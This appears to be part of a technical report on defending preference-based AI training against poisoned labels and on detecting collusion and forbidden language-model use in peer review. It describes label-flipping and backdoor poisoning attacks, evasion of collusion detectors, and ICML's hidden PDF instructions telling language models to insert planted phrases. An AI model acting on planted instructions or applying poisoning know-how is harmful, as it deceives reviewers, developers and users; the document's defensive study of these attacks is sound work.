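Distributionally robust training minimizes the loss on the worst dataset within a fixed distance of the real one. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, October 2026) presents a version that allows for changes in the prompts, the labels and the mix of user groups.

For labels, the method imagines an opponent who can flip each one with a probability of up to $\rho$. Let $m$ be the lead in score that the model gives the answer labeled better. The ordinary loss is $L(w,l) = \ln(1+\exp(-m))$, and reversing the label adds exactly $m$ to it. The opponent therefore flips with probability $\rho$ when $m$ is positive and not at all when it is negative, so the loss becomes

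$$L(w,l) + \rho\,\max(m,0)$$

The extra term penalizes confidence. For a single label, this loss is lowest at $m = \ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$. When $\rho$ is 10%, training stops increasing $m$ once the model gives the labeled answer a 90% chance of being better.

The noise-corrected loss does the opposite. In the same notation it equals

$$L(w,l) - \frac{e}{1-2e}\,m$$

so it rewards the model for being more confident in every label, including the false ones. This table shows the probability that each method would give the better answer on the subject with 200 labels, with $e$ and $\rho$ both set to 10%.

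| Labels on the subject | Ordinary loss | Noise-corrected loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 73% | 79% | 66% |
| 10% flipped at random | 68% | 73% | 62% |
| Coalition flips 47 | 49.5% | 49.4% | 50% |
| Coalition flips 80 | 33% | 29% | 40% |

When malicious labels reverse a preference, the worst-case loss turns a narrow reversal into a tie and weakens a clear one, but it doesn't restore the honest preference. It also weakens the model's preferences when all the labels are honest.

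Jian and Yang tested the label component on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping 10% to 40% of the labels. Every method they compared got worse as more labels were flipped. The noise-corrected loss did best when the flips were random. When the attacker flipped labels on the pairs with the clearest winners, a competing method, Dr. DPO, did well at low poisoning rates, and Jian and Yang's method did best at higher rates.

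The method lost little or no accuracy when trained on honest labels. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters picked the preferred answer 86.9% of the time with ordinary DPO and 85.6% with the label component added. The full method, with all three components, matched ordinary DPO on that model and did slightly better on the Llama model (90.6% against 88.8%). Dr. DPO scored about two points below ordinary DPO on the Qwen model and more than four points below it on the Llama model. All these figures come from short social media texts labeled by emotion, which are much simpler than chatbot answers.

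### Removing the pairs that could do the most harm

Also in October 2026, Yang and colleagues tested defenses against flips chosen to steer the model toward a particular policy. In their simplified model, the fixed push that a flip gives to training has the same size whichever way the label points, so an attacker can't disguise a pair by flipping it. One defense ranks all $N$ pairs by the size of the push and removes the top $K$, where $K$ is the most flips the developer expects. If $\delta$ is the largest push among the remaining pairs, the surviving flips can shift the average push by at most

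$$\frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

This discards $K$ of the most informative pairs, most of which may be honest. The developer can instead keep these pairs at reduced weight.

The main test used 160,000 pairs from Reddit, and each attack flipped 30% of the labels. The table shows how far each resulting policy was from one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels. The "penalty" discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. WDPO is an earlier distributionally robust method.

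| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Flips of the most influential pairs | Flips chosen to reach a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Noise-corrected loss | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Removal | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Removal and penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

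The noise-corrected loss was the best defense against random flips, but it did almost four times worse than no defense against the attack with a target policy. Removal worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it removes. Against the attack with a target policy, it caught only 42% of the flipped pairs, also discarded honest evidence, and did worse than ordinary DPO. The penalty accounted for most of the improvement there. WDPO did best against that attack, but its policy was about as far from the clean one even without an attack.

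These methods also received the number of labels the attacker had flipped. When the developer mistakenly removed 30% of the pairs from a clean dataset, the distance was 0.018, or 0.007 with the softer version.

A small coalition could not flip anywhere near 30% of the labels. In smaller tests on three datasets with 5% of the labels flipped, removal with a penalty left the policy at least twice as far from the clean policy as using no defense. With 30% flipped, it cut the distance by 40% to 65%. This defense could therefore do more harm than the attack itself when a coalition controls only a few percent of the labels. The tests used a very simple policy built on fixed text features, and distance from the clean policy is not a direct measure of quality, so the trade-off could differ for a full language model.

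Other methods look for labels that seem wrong and give them less weight. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (October 2026) tested one such method on a language model. When 30% of the labels were flipped, a model trained with ordinary DPO won 34.5% of its comparisons with a model trained on clean labels. The reweighted model won most of its comparisons with the clean-label model at every rate of flipping tested. The method flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the others. When 10% of the labels were flipped, fewer than a quarter of those it flagged were flipped ones.

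Giving less weight to labels that the model fits poorly is risky when a coalition supplies most of the labels on a subject, because the honest labels are then the ones that look wrong. Dr. DPO, which uses this approach, ended up at a distance of 1.066 in Yang and colleagues' attack with a target policy.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A developer can get a guarantee without guessing which labels are false. The method has three steps:

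1. Split the training data into separate parts, using a rule that looks at each example on its own.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Give each model one vote on every output.

Each poisoned example is in only one part, so it can change only one vote. Suppose 20 models vote 15 to 5 for an answer. Moving one vote from the winner to the loser narrows the lead by two, so four poisoned examples can bring the vote to 11 to 9, and a fifth can tie it. A result survives $k$ poisoned examples if the winner's lead is at least $2k+1$. This guarantee is called a certificate because it holds for any attack, including one by someone who knows the whole dataset and the training method.

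The guarantee is stronger against an attacker who wants one particular output. If the votes are 15 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, six poisoned examples could tie A with B, but making C win would take seven.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, February 2026) extended these certificates to written answers. Its models vote on each token in turn. Changing one token can change every token after it, so the guarantee for a whole answer is no stronger than the guarantee for its least secure token.

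One experiment split a preference dataset from Anthropic into 20 parts and used DPO to train three kinds of model on it, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The first token was guaranteed to stay the same for 86% to 95% of prompts with one poisoned example, and for 10% to 46% with nine. Nine is the most that 20 voters, one per part, can withstand even when they all agree. A run-off procedure raised the range for nine poisoned examples to 42% to 62%. But with nine poisoned examples, the text guaranteed to stay the same averaged only about one token.

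The defense did much better against a real attack than the certificates guaranteed. Ghitu and Wicker manipulated 10% of the preference data with the method that Fu and colleagues had used to make models mention a chosen name. In one test, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.49% of the time against the vote of 20 models. The vote reduced the success rate in all 24 comparisons, to 6% or less each time.

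No certificate covers this result, because poisoning 10% of the data is enough to put poisoned examples in every part. The defense may have worked because each model was trained on only a twentieth as many poisoned examples, which would matter if an attack depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. Voting also suppresses any behavior that most of the models show only occasionally, but it probably would not stop an attack that made every model mention the name most of the time.

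A certificate against the 212 poisoned pairs that damaged Rando and Tramèr's reward model would require at least 425 parts and a unanimous vote. Splitting their dataset into 425 parts would leave about 100 pairs in each.

### One vote per labeler

Splitting by example gives little protection against a labeler who supplies many examples. If one person's 212 false labels are spread at random over 20 parts, each part gets about 11, so the certificate no longer guarantees anything.

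The developer can instead put all of a labeler's work in the same part. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) is about networks of linked data, but it explains that the proof works for any unit an attacker might corrupt, as long as each unit affects only one part and its placement doesn't depend on the other units. If the unit is a labeler, four malicious labelers can't overturn a vote of 15 to 5, no matter how many labels each one supplied.

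There seems to be no published test of this on preference data, and the conditions are easy to break. If the developer moves labelers between parts to keep the parts equal in size, one labeler can affect where others are placed by submitting more work. If one labeler writes a prompt and another ranks the answers, both affect the same example, so both must belong to the same part. The developer can still choose the second labeler at random, but only from that part.

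The guarantee now depends on the number of malicious labelers, so it protects well against one prolific liar but poorly against a large coalition. If 50 of 1,000 labelers collude and the developer splits the workforce at random into 20 parts, the colluders will end up in about 18 or 19 of them. To withstand 50 colluders, the developer would need at least 101 parts, with about ten labelers in each.

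Fake accounts break the guarantee because the developer counts accounts, not people. If accounts cost $5 each, someone could buy 20 for $100. Assigned at random, those accounts would reach about 13 of the 20 parts, enough to overturn even a unanimous vote.

Putting people who might be connected in the same part works better than spreading them out. If each part contains one vendor's work, a coalition inside a vendor controls only one vote, however many members or accounts it has. With five vendors, two fully corrupted ones cannot change the result of a vote that would otherwise be unanimous. Like grouping coauthors at a conference, this does not stop strangers in different groups from colluding.

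### Cost and accuracy at current scale

Splitting adds little computation to training, because each example is still used once. Most of the extra computation comes after training, when every model has to vote on every output. In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. In the median case, an attacker would have needed to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to produce a different valid tool call. But an answer took 150 seconds on one processor instead of 0.3. Using more processors could restore the speed, but the total computation would stay the same.

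Retraining only the last three layers made the vote about six times faster, because the models could share the other layers. It also lowered the median guarantee from 249 to 163 examples and accuracy from 67% to 54%. The original model scored 40% without fine-tuning.

Few developers would run 20 copies of a leading model for every user. Using 20 reward models is more realistic, because they run only during training and could share most of their layers. The shared layers would have to be trained on data the attacker could not poison, since the certificate covers only the data the developer split.

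However, a panel of reward models would not certify the finished policy. If the poisoned labels changed no verdict during training, the run would proceed exactly as it would have without them. But a long run contains millions of verdicts, and some will be close. If even one changes, the policy may write different answers from then on, and the guarantee no longer applies.

More parts also leave less data for each model, which matters most on rare subjects. With 20 parts, a subject with 200 labels has about ten per part. If each model followed the majority of its ten labels and guessed when they were tied, about 93% of the models would still prefer the better answer. With 500 parts, about two-thirds of the models would see no labels on the subject. A large number of parts therefore works worst on rare subjects, which are also the ones a small coalition can most easily reverse.

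Where a program can check answers, the developer can train without preference labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* points out that this leaves an attacker no labels to corrupt, though other parts of the process remain exposed. For subjects that need human judgment, splitting a reward model's data into a few parts by vendor seems the most practical of these defenses. Even without the certificate, if one part's reward model disagrees with all the others on a subject, the developer knows whose labels to check first.

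## Detecting coordinated groups, hidden tests and penalties

Robust training limits the damage from false labels without identifying who supplied them. Conferences have also tried to catch the people responsible by searching their records for signs of coordination and by planting tests that only a rule-breaker should fail.

### Signs of a ring

A conference knows who bid on which paper, who wrote it and how well each reviewer's past work matches it. In their simulation of deals between strangers, Xing and Brian tested four kinds of detector that use these records:

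- An isolated-bid detector flags reviewers who bid on a paper unlike the others on their list.
- A cluster detector flags groups whose members bid on each other's papers unusually often.
- A cycle detector flags short loops, such as two people who bid on each other's papers.
- A mismatch detector flags reviewers who received papers much further from their expertise than the papers they would normally get.

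Colluders can evade each detector with little effort. They can hide a bid among others on similar papers, or form a ring of three so that no two people trade favors directly. They can also edit an abstract and trim a profile until the match looks genuine.

### Honest reviewers who look like colluders

People in a small field find the same papers interesting, so honest reviewers often bid on each other's work. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, counted how often this happened among 596 reviewers at AAMAS 2021, a conference on AI agents. They found 1,113 pairs who had bid on each other's papers, and 13 groups of six in which each member had bid on a paper by every other member. At least 300,000 overlapping groups of ten had 80% or more of the possible links. The exact counts are uncertain because the researchers assumed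 that all these reviewers were honest and had to guess authorship from declared conflicts of interest.

They then planted artificial rings in this dataset and in a larger one with synthetic bids, and ran established algorithms on both. Two of the algorithms had caught fraud on other platforms, such as fake followers on Twitter. They scored each result by overlap, which is the number of people in both the true ring and the detector's group, divided by the number in at least one of them. A detector that names 20 people, including all 10 members of a ring, scores 50%.

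When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, no algorithm averaged more than 31%. The ring was unusual, since neither dataset contained an honest group of ten with every link present. But an algorithm that isn't given a ring's size has to compare a small, tight group with larger, looser ones, and the algorithms tested often chose the wrong one.

Larger rings were easier to find. The best algorithm identified rings of 16 or more almost perfectly if the members bid on all of each other's papers. If they skipped a fifth of those bids, rings of up to 20 mostly escaped detection in the AAMAS data. Undetected colluders in that data got another ring member assigned to up to 30% of their papers, and up to 54% of these colluders had at least one paper reviewed by another member.

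Jecmen and colleagues used only data on bids and authorship. They suggest adding other evidence, such as text similarity and publication history, which might distinguish a ring from an ordinary research community.

### What an F1 score hides

Xing and Brian measured their detectors with the $F_1$ score, which combines two quantities. Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged people who really are colluders. Recall, $R$, is the share of colluders whom the detector flags. The score is

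$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The score is 1 for a perfect detector and close to 0 if either quantity is close to 0. The table shows the scores when 5% of reviewers colluded and the researchers set each detector to flag at most 5% of honest reviewers.

| How the colluders bid | Isolated bids | Clusters | Two-person cycles | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On each other's papers, without disguise | 0 | 0.069 | 0.156 | 0.047 |
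| With four cover bids for each dishonest one | 0 | 0.164 | 0.322 | 0.030 |
| In a ring of three or more | 0.079 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.049 |
| With manipulated text matching | 0 | 0.069 | 0.156 | 0.085 |
| With all three disguises | 0.127 | 0.216 | 0.115 | 0.063 |

The best score was 0.322, with 53% precision and 23% recall. At a conference with 450 colluders, this detector would flag about 104 of them and 93 honest people. Cover bids helped the detector, because a colluder who bids more widely is more likely to accidentally complete a loop with an honest author.

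The ceiling of 0.322 depends on the settings. With eight cover bids for each dishonest one, the score rose to 0.416. When the researchers let detectors flag up to 10% of honest reviewers, it reached 0.567 against undisguised pairs. Only 6.8% of honest reviewers belonged to a two-person cycle, so the detector could flag everyone who did. No setting produced a score above 0.228 against colluders who used all three disguises.

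Extending the search from cycles of two people to cycles of three raised the score against rings of three from 0.032 to 0.248, but extending it to four lowered the score to 0.144. With the four-person search, 18% of honest reviewers belonged to some cycle.

$F_1$ can rank detectors in the wrong order for an organizer who wants to punish colluders. Against all three disguises, the cluster detector had the highest $F_1$, but more than four in five of the people it flagged were honest. The isolated-bid detector had an $F_1$ of 0.127 and found only 6.8% of the colluders, but it flagged no honest reviewers. Heavy use of cover bids also raises a colluder's number of strong bids, a signal that none of the four detectors used. Colluders with eight cover bids made 13.4 strong bids on average, compared with 4.8 for honest reviewers.

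### How much detection is enough

A deal between strangers lasts only while each partner gives the next round at least the weight $\delta^*$, which rises with $d$, the chance of getting caught for each dishonest review. Setting $\delta^*$ equal to $\delta$, the weight that partners actually give the next round, and solving for $d$ gives the detection rate above which deals collapse:

$$d^* = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\delta b - c_e - \frac{c_b}{\rho}\right)$$

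As before, $\pi$ is the penalty, $b$ the value of a favorable review, $c_e$ the effort of writing a dishonest one, $c_b$ the cost of a bid and $\rho$ the chance that the bid leads to the assignment.

In the earlier example, where a language model writes the dishonest review, the partnership fails once the detection rate exceeds about 14%. If organizers raise detection from 5% to 10%, the value of keeping the deal falls from 126 points to 74. The pair carries on because cheating the partner once brings only 31 points. At 15%, keeping the deal is worth 22 points, less than the gain from cheating, so the partnership fails.

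Doubling the detection rate can therefore leave the number of colluding pairs unchanged if both the old and new rates are below the threshold. The organizers catch more people, but those they miss still have no reason to stop. Real colluders differ, so each improvement in detection should break up some partnerships, and collusion would collapse less suddenly than the formula implies.

Xing and Brian calculate a threshold of 11.3% for their default case. In their simulation of 20,000 agents, collusion collapsed at 7.9%, because colluders competed for the same assignments and larger groups were easier to spot. Both figures are based on a penalty five times as large as the benefit of one favorable review, and nobody knows the real value. If the penalty in the example only equaled that benefit, organizers would have to catch 71% of dishonest reviews.

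The detection rate that deters collusion is the share of colluders whose guilt organizers can establish, and bids alone rarely establish it. Xing and Brian conclude from the low $F_1$ scores that conferences are far below the threshold, but $F_1$ is not a detection rate. The cycle detector found 23% of colluders who used cover bids. That would be more than enough if organizers could punish everyone it flagged, but they can't, because almost half of those people were honest.

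### The hidden test at ICML 2026

ICML 2026 used a test that produces much stronger evidence, although it was looking for forbidden use of language models and not for collusion. The conference had two policies. One banned language models from reviewing altogether, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. Only reviewers who had chosen the ban or said they would accept either policy worked under the ban. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how the organizers enforced it:

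1. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, that told any language model to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the reviews for the planted phrases.
4. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden instruction.

The test flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers, and the organizers deleted these reviews. If the test flagged more than half of a reviewer's reviews, the organizers also deleted the rest and removed that person from the reviewer pool. This happened to 51 reviewers.

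Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, meaning authors nominated to review in return for having their own submission reviewed. ICML rejected the 497 papers tied to them, about 2% of all submissions. The other 108 had no papers tied to their reviewing that ICML could reject.

### Why the test rarely accuses an honest reviewer

The method comes from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. They point out that a detector based on writing style would repeatedly accuse an honest person who happened to write like a language model. Conferences also check tens of thousands of reviews, so even a tiny error rate per review can produce several false accusations. Choosing phrases at random avoids the first problem because the choice doesn't depend on how anyone writes.

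Using two phrases takes care of the second. The chance of drawing any particular pair is less than one in ten billion. An honest review may contain several phrases from the dictionary, which raises the chance of a false match. If every review contained eight, the chance that both planted phrases were among them would be

$$\frac{8}{170{,}000}\times\frac{7}{169{,}999}\approx 1.9\times10^{-9}$$

Over the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban, this adds up to about 0.0001. ICML reported the same figure for its family-wise error probability, the chance of wrongly flagging even one of those reviews, but it calculated that figure differently. The eight phrases are only an illustration.

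A reviewer can easily evade the test by finding and removing the instruction or by rewriting the model's output. The test also fails if the model ignores the instruction, though in trials shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed it more than 80% of the time. The method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and Agarwal and colleagues say that it may catch only the most careless reviewers, who upload the paper and paste the answer. However, rewording alone may not remove the marker. In experiments by Rao and colleagues with older models, more than 94% of marked reviews kept their marker after another language model paraphrased them.

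### What the test missed

An anonymous survey after the conference suggests that most violations went undetected. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 165 of 732 reviewers under the ban (22.5%) admitted using a language model. The survey excluded everyone the test had caught. Answering was voluntary, and award-winning reviewers were overrepresented, but correcting for this raised the figure only to 23.3%.

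About 11,000 reviewers worked under the ban. If the respondents were typical and truthful, about 2,400 reviewers broke the rule undetected, in addition to the 506 who were caught, so the test would have found roughly one violator in six. Many of those it missed probably did something milder than pasting in a whole review. Across both policies, reviewers who used a model most often used it to polish their own text or understand the paper, which would rarely carry a planted phrase into the review.

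The ban still changed behavior. ICML randomly assigned a policy to some of the reviewers who would accept either one. A commercial AI-text detector classified 48.2% of sampled reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive rules. Such detectors make mistakes, but the difference between randomly assigned groups is more reliable than either percentage. ICML accepted papers at almost the same rate under both policies, 27.0% of those randomly moved to the ban and 26.5% of those left under the permissive rules.

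Reviewers who admitted inappropriate use often blamed their workload or said the rules were unclear. Several respondents praised the hidden test but said it was already obsolete. Others wanted conferences to provide an approved model that logs its use, which would make violations easier to detect without a hidden test.

NeurIPS used hidden instructions later in 2026, and some reviewers noticed them. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes a reviewer, Sören Auer, who saw the text when he converted PDFs to Word documents. He at first rejected one paper because he assumed its authors were trying to manipulate AI reviewers, but withdrew the rejection after finding similar text in a second paper. NeurIPS told reviewers who noticed the instructions not to penalize the authors, but it could not reach those who rejected a paper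 without saying why.

The phrases NeurIPS planted included ordinary wording such as "The claims of the paper." NeurIPS declined to explain its method, so it is unclear whether the conference drew phrases at random for each paper, as ICML did. Without a random draw, wording this common would be weak evidence against anyone.

### Penalties that reach co-authors

When ICML rejected a paper because of its reciprocal reviewer, every co-author lost the paper too. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* also lets organizers reject all of an author's submissions for collusion, neglected reviewing or hidden instructions meant to win a favorable AI review. The penalty for hidden instructions applies even if some authors didn't know about them. ICML also keeps a list of violators and may share it with other conferences and journals.

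Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, call the widest version of the penalty "cascading desk rejections." If one paper breaks the rules, ICML may reject every paper by any of its authors. Suppose a student colludes on a paper with a professor who has ten submissions. ICML could reject all ten, including papers whose other authors have never met the student. The organizers say they want this to make heads of research groups more vigilant.

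Shared penalties can deter people who would not be deterred by a personal one. A student with one weak paper has little to lose alone but may fear getting a supervisor's papers rejected too. Co-authors also see drafts and messages that organizers don't. However, shared penalties give a co-author who discovers the cheating late a strong reason to keep quiet, since reporting it could get their own papers rejected. A resentful collaborator could also use a single hidden instruction to get many people's papers rejected.

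Penalties this wide require near certainty. ICML's random phrases come close to that standard for detecting language model use. A cycle detector that is wrong about almost half the people it flags is not accurate enough to justify such penalties, so organizers should use it only to decide whom to investigate. They could also keep flagged pairs from reviewing each other, which harms an honest reviewer far less than an accusation does.

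### Hidden tests for labelers

An AI developer can mix items with known answers into a labeler's ordinary work. If a share $h$ of all items are hidden tests and a labeler lies on $m$ items, the chance that at least one lie falls on a test is

$$1-(1-h)^m$$

If 2% of items are hidden tests, a labeler who lies on 10 items gets caught with probability $1-0.98^{10}$, or 18%. If 20 labelers each lie on 10 items, the chance of catching at least one is $1-0.98^{200}$, or 98%.

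These figures assume that labelers can't recognize the tests, that tests are as common among the items they lie about as among other items, that each item is an independent draw and that one wrong answer proves guilt. Even with a 98% chance of catching at least one member, the tests would catch fewer than four of the 20 on average. The rest could continue unless someone who was caught named them or the developer had another way to link them.

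One wrong answer on a hidden test is rarely proof of dishonesty, because honest people make mistakes. If honest labelers get 5% of the tests wrong, someone who labels 1,000 items and sees 20 tests has a 64% chance of missing at least one. Dismissing people after one miss would remove most of the honest labelers within a week or so. The developer should instead send anyone who misses a test more tests on similar subjects.

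Hidden tests also have to cover whatever the coalition is targeting. Reversing a typical preference on a subject with 200 labels takes 47 false ones. With 2% hidden tests, the developer would have a 61% chance of exposing at least one of those false labels if it had written tests on that subject, and no chance if all the tests concern other subjects. Hidden tests also can't expose a backdoor whose trigger word appears in none of them, and the developer can't write a test for a trigger it doesn't know about.

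Auditing finished work avoids this gap. The developer has a trusted person repeat a random sample of real labels, so the sample includes rare subjects and triggers in proportion, and labelers can't tell in advance which items will be audited. Suppose 200 labelers supply about 212 labels each, and one of them has falsified all of theirs. A 2% audit would check about four of that person's labels, and the trusted person would disagree with all four. But if the trusted person disagrees with 27% of honest labels, about one honest labeler in the 200 would also have all four rejected. Checking another 20 labels from each of these two labelers would almost certainly show which one was falsifying.

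A liar who falsifies only 10 labels out of thousands is much harder to find. An audit might catch one of the false labels, but it would look like another honest disagreement. Audits work better on questions where honest people nearly always agree, such as whether an answer gives instructions for a crime.

### Comparing labelers with each other

Comparing labelers' answers with each other costs less than having a trusted person check them, but it detects carelessness more easily than sabotage. If honest labelers independently choose the better answer 73% of the time, two of them agree on about 61% of items. Someone who clicks at random agrees with others 50% of the time, and the difference is obvious after 1,000 comparisons. Someone who lies on 10 of 1,000 items lowers their agreement rate by about 0.2 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves it by 1.5 points.

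A developer could instead look for pairs of labelers who agree with each other suspiciously often, as cluster detectors do with bids. Random assignment helps keep colluders apart, but it also leaves too few shared items to compare their labels. If the developer draws three of 1,000 labelers for each of 100,000 items, any two labelers share an average of only 0.6 items. To get enough overlap, the developer would have to give the same batch of items to many labelers. At a dollar per label, having 1,000 people label 50 items would cost $50,000.

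Even when labelers have rated enough of the same items to compare, agreement is weak evidence of collusion, because honest labelers from one region or profession may share opinions, just as honest reviewers in one field share interests. A developer who removed every group of labelers who agree closely could remove a minority view from the data.

### Catching labelers who copy from a model

Labelers use language models too. If they must explain their choices in writing, a developer could hide an instruction in the items that tells a model to include random phrases in the explanation, as ICML did with papers. When labelers only choose between two answers, the instruction can tell the model which one to choose.

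If the developer picks that answer by tossing a coin, an honest labeler will match the instruction half the time, whatever their taste. The chance of matching on all 24 marked items is $1/2^{24}$, or about one in 17 million. With 1,000 labelers, the chance of falsely accusing anyone is about 0.00006, similar to ICML's figure.

A model that followed each instruction only 80% of the time would match half of the remaining items by chance, for a total of 90%. It would match all 24 only about 8% of the time, so the developer would need more marked items and a rule that allows some misses. The developer would also have to keep the marked items out of the training data, since their labels may reflect the coin toss. Like the NeurIPS reviewers, a labeler who found an instruction might blame the answer's author, so the developer should announce in advance that such tests exist.

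### Which penalties carry over

A conference can punish a dishonest reviewer by rejecting the reviewer's own papers, but a developer needs other penalties for hired labelers. It can withhold pay, end the contract or warn the vendor's other clients, though a warning risks spreading a false accusation. These penalties can deter people who need the job, but a large enough bribe outweighs them. Suppose the job is worth $2,000 to a labeler and telling ten lies carries an 18% chance of losing it. The expected loss is $360, so the labeler would profit from any larger bribe. Someone with many fake accounts loses only what an account cost when one is banned.

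If the developer concludes that a labeler lied, it can remove all of that person's labels and retrain. This is the one remedy that takes away the attacker's gain instead of adding a penalty. Discarding a few hundred labels from a large dataset does little harm, so the developer can do this on weaker evidence than it would need to dismiss someone. The remedy comes too late if a model trained on those labels has already been released.

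A penalty on the vendor would resemble the penalties on co-authors. A contract could deny payment for a whole batch if audits find organized fraud in it. The vendor can see login records and working hours that the developer can't, and the penalty would give it a reason to check them. The vendor would also have a reason to hide any fraud it found, so the contract should set a much smaller penalty for fraud that the vendor reports itself.

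Most of these sanctions have no equivalent for an AI judge, which has no submissions to reject, no wages to lose and no career that a ban could damage. A developer can replace a faulty judge, retrain it or give its verdicts less weight, but the threat of these repairs does not deter the judge from making the next mistake. Financial and legal penalties can still apply to the people who poisoned the judge or the company that supplies it.

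Hidden tests remain useful for AI judges, and the developer can run thousands of them at little cost. A judge that hasn't changed since the test should behave much the same on similar items, whereas a labeler can pass every test and accept a bribe the next day. But if the developer retrains a judge on the tests it failed, those tests no longer measure how it handles items it hasn't seen, so the developer should keep a separate set that it never uses for training.

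A rule like ICML's cascading one makes sense for models as a way to find related faults. When one judge fails a test, the developer should recheck every judge from the same family or trained on the same labels. A false alarm can't be unfair to a model the way it can be to a co-author, and rerunning the tests takes little effort.
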